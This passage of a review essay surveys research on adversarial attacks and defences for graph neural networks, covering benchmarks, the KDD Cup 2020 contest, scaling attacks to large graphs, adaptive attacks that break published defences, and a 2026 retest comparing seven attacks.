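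*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, calls gradient attacks "a powerful research tool" but considers that most defences against them take a lot of resources for what they achieve in that field. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases that others had described as real attacks, mostly from the public collection MITRE ATLAS. Academics had carried out some of them without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. The paper argues that changes to the surrounding system could often have reduced the risk. The lender, for example, could ask for proof of income, which an applicant couldn't replace by adding respectable contacts.

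Grosse and colleagues still thought that companies whose systems match the academic assumptions have to defend those systems, even if there are few such companies. That seems right where one failure would do serious damage, but cheaper measures may be enough for a shop that loses a few pounds to each fake review.

Researchers who accept the worst-case argument can study attacks on GNNs without waiting for a fraudster to carry one out. The argument gave them a reason to continue that had little to do with incidents at companies, and may help explain why so few papers cited such incidents.

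The argument does require them to find the worst case, or at least come close, which a weak attack won't do.

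## Benchmarks, contests and later tests of the results

A weak attack makes a model look safer than it is, so the value of this research depends on how hard the researchers tried to break their models. For several years, a newcomer could get a publishable result without trying very hard, because small public graphs, free code and a contest supplied most of what a paper needed. Starting in 2021, a few groups repeated the experiments under stricter conditions and found that many of the original claims no longer held.

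### What a newcomer could download

Researchers usually started with Cora, a graph of 2,708 papers and 5,069 links. A table with an entry for every pair of papers takes up about 29 megabytes, small enough for any laptop. On Cora, Ngo and colleagues needed about 20 seconds to attack 50 papers with Nettack, changing one link for each, and about two seconds to train GNNGuard. They used fast graphics cards, but the attack needed only 65 megabytes of graphics memory. A student with an ordinary computer could run dozens of these experiments in an afternoon.

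The student also needed working code for the older methods, and from 2020 a free software library provided it. The paper that introduced it, *DeepRobust* (2020), gives its main goal as a comprehensive, easy-to-use platform for researchers interested in attacks and defences, and leaves larger datasets for later. Someone with an idea for a new defence could now test it against Nettack without having to code the attack themselves. Two of the library's four authors, Jin and Tang, had also worked on Pro-GNN. As the survey *Trustworthy AI* (2021) notes, the library covers both images and graphs, so someone who used it to attack image models already had the graph attacks installed.

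In 2020, the KDD Cup, a contest attached to the KDD conference, included a track on attacking and defending graph models. THUDM's *GIAAD*, a public archive of the contest, credits the data to the contest platform Biendata and a team at Tsinghua University. The data was a graph of 659,574 academic papers and 2,878,577 links, with labels released for all but the 50,000 test papers. Attackers could add up to 500 fake papers, each with up to 100 links, but could not alter the existing papers. They could therefore add up to 50,000 false links, less than 2% of the total but enough to give every test paper one false neighbour.

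The contest resembled real fraud more closely than most experiments of the time did. The attackers had to add nodes, as someone creating fake accounts would, and the graph was more than 200 times the size of Cora. Entrants didn't need data from a company, although one of the 12 best defences came from a team named after the Japanese phone company NTT Docomo. The archive contains those 12 defences and the 28 best attacks, so anyone can test a new defence against attacks that entrants designed to win the contest.

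The contest also rewarded tricks that wouldn't work elsewhere. According to THUDM, most of the best defences filtered out likely fakes, such as papers with more than 90 links. This catches attackers who use nearly all of the 100 links they were allowed, but attackers had a reason to do that only in the contest. The defenders had also seen every genuine paper before the attack, so they could treat anything new as fake. A bank can't treat every new customer as fake, because genuine customers are also new at some point.

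*Graph Adversarial Attacks and Defense*, by Pham, Pham and Dang, is a peer-reviewed paper based on their work on the contest data. Their attack added links at random and then used gradients to adjust the features. For their defence, they filtered and rescaled the features, trained GCNs, and kept the models that were most accurate and most robust to their own attacks. The work was sensible for a contest, but a defence chosen this way may still fail against other people's attacks.

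Zheng, Zou (who had also worked on the contest) and colleagues complained in *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (2021) that earlier papers used different graphs, different splits between training and test data, and different limits on the attacker, so nobody could compare the results fairly. Their benchmark fixed these choices and supplied seven types of GNN, 12 attacks and five defences. With about a page of code, a newcomer could load a graph, train a GCN, attack it with fake nodes and compare the score with others on a public leaderboard.

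For their benchmark, Zheng and colleagues chose evasion attacks in which the attacker can't see inside the model, and had the models classify nodes that were absent during training. They considered this the most common situation in practice, since companies train a model first and then keep it secret. Industrial use therefore influenced how some researchers set up their tests. But the attackers in the benchmark still see the whole graph, which few outsiders could do at a company. The benchmark also left out poisoning attacks and attacks on single chosen nodes, as Ngo and colleagues later pointed out, so researchers who worked on attacks like Nettack went on using their own set-ups.

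### Larger graphs

In *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021), Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues called the graphs in earlier studies "tiny". They found this worrying because companies were already using GNNs at internet scale. Researchers had often treated PubMed, a graph of 19,717 papers, as large.

The obstacle was memory. A graph has relatively few links, but an attacker who wants the best new link has to consider every pair of nodes, which takes $4n^2$ bytes for a graph of $n$ nodes at four bytes per pair.

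| Graph | Nodes | Memory for all pairs | Memory for existing links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 2,800 | 36 MB | 0.2 MB |
| PubMed | 19,700 | 1.6 GB | 1.8 MB |
| arXiv citations | 169,300 | 115 GB | 23 MB |
| Amazon products | 2.4 million | 24,000 GB | 2.5 GB |
| Papers100M | 111 million | 49 million GB | 32 GB |

Geisler and colleagues' attack, PR-BCD, avoids storing all the pairs by drawing a random sample of possible changes and computing gradients only for those. It then keeps the promising ones, replaces the rest with a fresh sample, and repeats. The attack works without examining most of the pairs in a very large graph because many different links do similar damage. Training a model on the arXiv graph and attacking it took less than two minutes.

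They also found that many earlier attacks on whole graphs had tried to raise the wrong quantity, the average loss $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Suppose there are two classes and the model already misclassifies a node, with $p = 0.10$. Lowering $p$ to 0.05 raises the loss by 0.69 but causes no new error. For a node with $p = 0.55$, lowering $p$ to 0.45 raises the loss by only 0.20 but makes the prediction wrong. An attack that maximizes the loss will choose the first change and waste its budget on nodes that are already misclassified. Ma and colleagues had seen a similar problem in 2020, when their attack kept raising the loss but soon stopped producing errors.

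One of the replacements that Geisler and colleagues proposed was

$$L' = \tanh\left( \max_{c \neq y} z_c - z_y \right)$$

where $z_c$ is the model's score for class $c$ and $y$ is the correct class. This function is nearly flat for nodes that the model gets badly wrong and for nodes that it is very sure about, so the attack concentrates on close calls. Better losses could double the strength of an attack on the same graph with the same budget. Earlier papers had therefore underestimated how easily attackers could damage these models.

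Large graphs were vulnerable too. On the Amazon graph, changing about 2% of the links cut accuracy to below 60%, roughly the level of a model that ignores links. On Papers100M, changing a quarter of a target's links fooled an ordinary model about 90% of the time. A defence by the same researchers reduced that rate to about 30%. It replaces the average over neighbours with something close to a median, which a few extreme values can't move far. In the lending example, the applicant passed with two new links because the mean fell to 0.46. The median would still have been 0.5, so the applicant would have needed a third link.

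These attackers knew the model, the labels and the whole graph, so the results show what is possible in the worst case. The graph Pinterest described in 2018 had about 27 times as many nodes as even Papers100M.

### Attacks designed for each defence

Researchers had mostly tested the early defences against attacks designed for an ordinary GCN. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, a conference paper from late 2022, Mujkanovic, Geisler and two colleagues sorted 49 published defences by how they work. Before running any experiments, they picked seven, usually the most cited of each kind. These included the similarity rule of Wu and colleagues, the low-rank method of Entezari and colleagues, Pro-GNN, GNNGuard and Geisler's median defence. They then designed an attack against each defence, using full knowledge of how that defence worked.

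The similarity rule took about half an hour to break, because an attacker who knows it can simply avoid the links it deletes.

Attacking the low-rank method took about three days, because rebuilding the graph from its strongest patterns makes the gradients too unstable to follow. Mujkanovic and colleagues used a simpler approximation to plan their attack, weighting each possible change by how well it fits those patterns and would therefore survive the rebuilding. The best attacks often added links to nodes that already had many. On Cora-ML, changing 2% of the links brought accuracy below 24%.

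Attacks on Pro-GNN needed more adjustment. The first ones worked only if the defender started training from the same random numbers as the attacker. Planning the attack against several trained copies of Pro-GNN at once solved this.

Deleting links was unusually effective against GNNGuard, probably because GNNGuard can cut a suspicious link but cannot restore a missing one. This is a little reassuring for fraud detection, since fraudsters can rarely delete the records that a bank holds about them.

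To summarise the results without choosing a single budget, Mujkanovic and colleagues plotted accuracy $c(b)$ against the budget $b$. For attacks on the whole graph, they measured the area above the accuracy $a$ of a model that ignores links:

$$R = \int_0^{b_0} \big( c(b) - a \big)\, db$$

At $b_0$ the two models are equally accurate, and beyond that point the defender would get better accuracy by ignoring the graph. Compared with attacks planned on an ordinary GCN, the new attacks reduced such areas by 40% on average, which is not the same as a fall of 40 percentage points in accuracy. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN, and most of the others did about the same as one. In some tests, the median defence and GRAND, a method that trains on randomly altered copies of the data, kept some advantage.

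The test was fair to the defences because the researchers first adjusted each one's settings to make it as robust as possible. However, the main experiments used only the Cora-ML and Citeseer datasets, and they assumed that the attacker knew everything. Most real attackers know far less, so the results are more useful as evidence against the papers' claims than as a forecast of what fraudsters would achieve.

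Image researchers had already had this problem. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting attacks on image models, and in 2018 they and Anish Athalye broke seven of nine defences. Both results came out before Wu and colleagues published their defence in 2019. Graph researchers had borrowed attacks and ideas for defences from image research, but hardly any of them adopted its new standard for testing. This fits the explanation that they copied a research programme along with its mistakes. A security team that had to protect a working system would probably have asked sooner what an attacker who knew about the defence would do.

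### When an attack changes the right answer

All of these tests count a changed prediction as an error. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) examines whether they should. If links are evidence about a node, changing enough of them may change the right answer, and a model that keeps its old prediction is then too robust. Nettack's usual budget is the target's number of links plus two, so an attacker could delete all of a paper's citation links and add two new ones. It isn't obvious that a model should still give the same answer after that.

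Researchers could ask people whether an altered image still showed the same thing, but people can't judge a graph by looking at it. Five years after Nettack, *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* found no earlier work on attacks against node classification that explicitly addressed whether the changes preserved the graph's meaning. The paper uses a reference classifier, a rule that stands in for the correct answer, much as a counting program did in Dai and colleagues' first experiment.

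The problem is less serious if the new links are fake. A good model should ignore links to strangers whom a loan applicant has paid to accept invitations, but perhaps not links to a reliable group that the applicant has really joined. An experiment on a citation graph can't distinguish these cases, because the researchers insert a link and assume the old label is still correct. When an attacker can change many links, some attacks counted as successes may therefore have produced correct predictions, and some defences may get credit for preserving predictions that should have changed.

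### Seven attacks under the same rules

The largest retest so far, a 2026 study by Ngo and colleagues, compared seven attacks on six graphs, against four ordinary GNNs and nine defended ones. One attack was the researchers' own simple baseline, which uses nodes' features and numbers of links to choose which links to change, without gradients or a surrogate model. Another was GOttack, which four of the five researchers had published the year before.

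For each smaller graph, they split the nodes into training, validation and test data in five ways. Each time, they tuned the model on clean data, as a company would, and chose 50 test nodes that it classified correctly. They attacked these nodes one at a time with a budget of one to five links, and recorded the errors before and after retraining. They repeated each split three times, which made 750 attempts for each combination of attack, model, graph and budget.

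The table shows the percentage of targets that the model misclassified after one changed link, without retraining.

| Attack | Cora, GCN | Cora, GNNGuard | PubMed, GCN | Squirrel, GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 29.6 | 6.8 | 33.7 | 1.9 |
| FGA | 27.9 | 6.7 | 35.6 | 62.4 |
| PGD | 29.3 | 6.8 | 34.1 | 47.7 |
| PR-BCD | 32.1 | 8.1 | 29.6 | 69.9 |
| SGA | 26.3 | 8.4 | 34.3 | 52.0 |
| GOttack | 28.5 | 8.4 | 35.9 | 13.3 |
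| Simple baseline | 13.2 | 6.3 | 10.9 | 24.9 |

On Cora, the six published attacks were within six percentage points of each other against the GCN, and each varied by about four or five points between runs, so a paper could easily have reported any of several as the best. All six clearly beat the simple baseline against the GCN, but against GNNGuard the baseline did nearly as well as Nettack.

The attacks ranked in a completely different order on Squirrel, a graph of Wikipedia pages in which linked pages often belong to different classes. Nettack, one of the stronger attacks on Cora, fooled the GCN on only 1.9% of targets in Squirrel. This may be because attacks like Nettack tend to give a node neighbours unlike itself, and nodes in Squirrel already have many. Most of the early papers tested only graphs in which neighbours tend to be alike, so they couldn't have shown this difference.

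The results for defences also depended on the choice of graph. On Chameleon, another Wikipedia graph, no attack on GNNGuard succeeded, because GNNGuard had cut every link in the graph. Changing the links had no effect on its predictions, since the model no longer used them.

### Which nodes to attack

Many researchers had copied the way Zügner and colleagues chose their targets in 2018: ten nodes that the model classified confidently, ten that it barely classified correctly, and 20 at random. Most nodes in a citation graph have few links, so this method selects few highly connected targets. Ngo and colleagues deliberately included ten nodes with the most links and ten with the fewest.

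The difference matters because a single false neighbour has less influence in a larger group. In the lending example, if an applicant with $d$ contacts has a neighbourhood mean of $m$, adding a contact with a score of $x$ changes the mean by

$$\frac{x - m}{d + 2}$$

Adding a contact who scores 0.1 to two contacts with a mean score of 0.70 lowers the mean by 0.20. Adding the same contact to 50 contacts with that mean lowers it by about 0.01.

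In the experiments, attacks fooled undefended models on only 5% to 28% of the nodes with the most links, even after the models were retrained on the altered graph. Attacks that changed features succeeded on 95% of nodes with few links and 12% of nodes with many. Ngo and colleagues concluded that earlier evaluations had systematically overstated the strength of the attacks and the weakness of the models.

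A different mix of targets can also reverse a ranking, so two papers could honestly report opposite results for the same attacks. In an invented example, attack A succeeds on 62% of targets with few links and 5% of those with many, while attack B succeeds on 60% and 25%. If one target in 20 has many links, A has the higher overall success rate, 59.2% to 58.3%. If one in five does, B leads by 53.0% to 50.6%.

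There isn't a single correct mix of targets with many and few links. Mujkanovic and colleagues set the attacker's budget in proportion to the target's number of links, because the number of changes needed to fool a model usually grows with it. Under this budget, nodes with many links lose much of their advantage. A fixed budget is more realistic if each false link is equally hard for the attacker to add. A fraudster who has just opened an account also has few links, so the targets with few links that papers overrepresented may matter most in fraud detection.

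### Which model to attack

Ngo and colleagues trained models 453,461 times, and 354,501 of those runs (78%) were used to choose settings before any attack. For an ordinary GCN, they tried 2,187 combinations of settings on each split of the data. Many earlier studies had chosen one set of settings in advance and attacked the resulting model, even if nobody would have used it in practice.

Tuning affected robustness, but not always in the same direction. On Cora and Citeseer, the tuned models were generally easier to fool. For the SGA attack on a GNN called GIN, the error rate after retraining differed by about 15% on average. On PubMed, tuning sometimes made the models more robust, especially one called GraphSAGE. So no simple correction would make the older results comparable.

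The type of model attacked also affected the ranking. PR-BCD's changes were chosen using a GCN. They beat Nettack's in 10 of 15 evasion tests against other GCNs on the three citation graphs, but were less effective against other types of model. A paper that tested PR-BCD only on GCNs would therefore have made it look better than a paper that tested it on several types.

Which attack did best also depended on how many links it could change. With one changed link, PR-BCD won the most evasion tests on undefended models, though only four of 12. With two to five, Nettack won 36 of 48. Nettack also had the best average rank on these graphs after retraining. It dated from 2018, and after eight years and well over a hundred more papers on attacks, it was still hard to beat on the kind of graph that most of those papers used.

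Ngo and colleagues traced some of the confusion to the original papers. The evaluation of Nettack lacked public data splits and standard deviations, and the code for evaluating FGA was never made public. They were equally critical of their own tests of GOttack, which used fixed settings and did not vary the data split. Their criticism that Geisler and colleagues hadn't compared PR-BCD with Nettack seems mistaken, because that team did compare the two on Cora-ML and found PR-BCD slightly stronger.

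The two studies also rank PR-BCD and SGA differently. On the arXiv graph, Geisler and colleagues changed a quarter of each target's links and fooled a GCN on 92% of targets with PR-BCD and 58% with SGA. Ngo and colleagues changed one link per target on the same graph and fooled a GCN on 23% with PR-BCD and 37% with SGA. In the first study PR-BCD attacked the GCN directly, while in the second its changes had to be computed on a surrogate model. The studies also used different budgets and targets. Both results may be correct, but a reader who saw only one would be misled about which attack is better.

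Graph size still limited attacks in 2026. On the arXiv graph, only PR-BCD, SGA and the simple baseline finished the full set of tests within the 120-hour limit. FGA and PGD ran out of memory, and Nettack took about 21 minutes for a single target. Ngo and colleagues noted that this graph is small by industry standards.

### Two tests of GNNGuard

Ngo and colleagues found GNNGuard to be the best defence on the three citation graphs. Attacks that changed one link fooled it on an average of 5% of targets before retraining and 6% afterwards. But Mujkanovic and colleagues found GNNGuard and six other defences less robust than reported.

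The attackers in the two studies knew different things. Ngo and colleagues wanted a practical test in which neither side knows the other's methods, so they left out attacks designed to get around a defence's main mechanism. They repeated the warning about image research's "bitter lesson", but most of their own figures for defended models come from tests without such attacks, the kind the warning is about.

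As a partial check, they ran PR-BCD directly against defended models and found that it did only marginally better or worse than the version planned on a surrogate. This is weak evidence that the defences are sound. GNNGuard cuts links between very different nodes, and a gradient-based attack gets no useful signal from a cut link. A general-purpose attack doesn't adjust for such problems, whereas Mujkanovic and colleagues switched off the cut-offs while they planned an attack and switched them back on for the final test.

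The simple baseline gives another reason to doubt the low error rates. It was the most effective attack in 19 of 45 evasion tests against defended models on the citation graphs, and in 26 of 30 tests against GRAND, including those with retraining. If a method without gradients or a surrogate can find more errors than Nettack, Nettack's result can't have been the worst case. Some defences may just have become good at stopping the particular changes that well-known attacks make.

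The 2026 figures are a reasonable guide to what would happen if someone downloaded a published attack and ran it against a company's model. They give little indication of what an attacker could do after finding out how the defence works, and Zheng and colleagues thought it unreasonable to assume that a defence could stay completely secret. Tests that give the attacker full knowledge assume too much, since very few outsiders will ever see a bank's model and its whole graph. GNNGuard may therefore be useful in practice even though its original paper overstated its robustness.

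### How much of the growth was reliable knowledge

Some findings held up in every retest. Changing a few well-chosen links makes an ordinary GNN much less accurate. Geisler et al., Mujkanovic et al. and Ngo et al. all found this, using different methods and graphs. Attacks on nodes with few links need fewer changes. The dispute over testing also doesn't affect the certificates, because a proof covers every attack within its assumptions.

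The claims about progress are much less secure, especially those about defences. All seven defences that Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked were less robust than their papers had reported. Suppose that 16 of the 49 defences on their list, about a third, had been as robust as reported. The chance of picking seven at random without finding any of those 16 would be

$$\binom{33}{7} \Big/ \binom{49}{7} \approx 0.05$$

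So probably fewer than a third of these defences were sound. The seven weren't a random sample, but they were mostly the best-known defences of their kind, and there's no obvious reason to expect the others to be better. Of the 169 defences in Jintang Li's list, 161 date from 2022 or earlier, so their authors had little chance to learn from these results.

Attack papers had a different problem. Ngo and colleagues observed that researchers often tested new attacks under more favourable conditions than the older attacks they compared them with. Nobody has to cheat for this to produce false progress. Suppose a new attack is no better than an old one, and a researcher can choose among six set-ups, each with an independent 50% chance of favouring the new attack. The chance that at least one of them favours it is

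$$1 - 0.5^6 \approx 0.98$$

A researcher can easily find six set-ups by varying the graph, the model, the budget and the way of choosing targets. The researcher may even have good reasons for picking the one that works, such as following an earlier paper.

This supports the explanation that the research grew partly because it was easy to start. Each paper needed a small graph, some free code and a favourable comparison, and the next paper could use a slightly different comparison. The number of papers is a poor measure of how much researchers had learned about protecting a GNN, but some of the work was still useful. The retests relied on the same graphs, attacks and code, and researchers could break the defences only because they had been published.

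The retests also offer a little evidence that industrial demand was weak. Most of the people who ran them worked at universities, and several had helped develop the early attacks and certificates. Wu and colleagues published their defence in 2019, but no paper reported until late 2022 that an informed attacker could break it with half an hour's work. A bank that relied on the defence would have had good reason to test it much earlier, although it might not have published the result.
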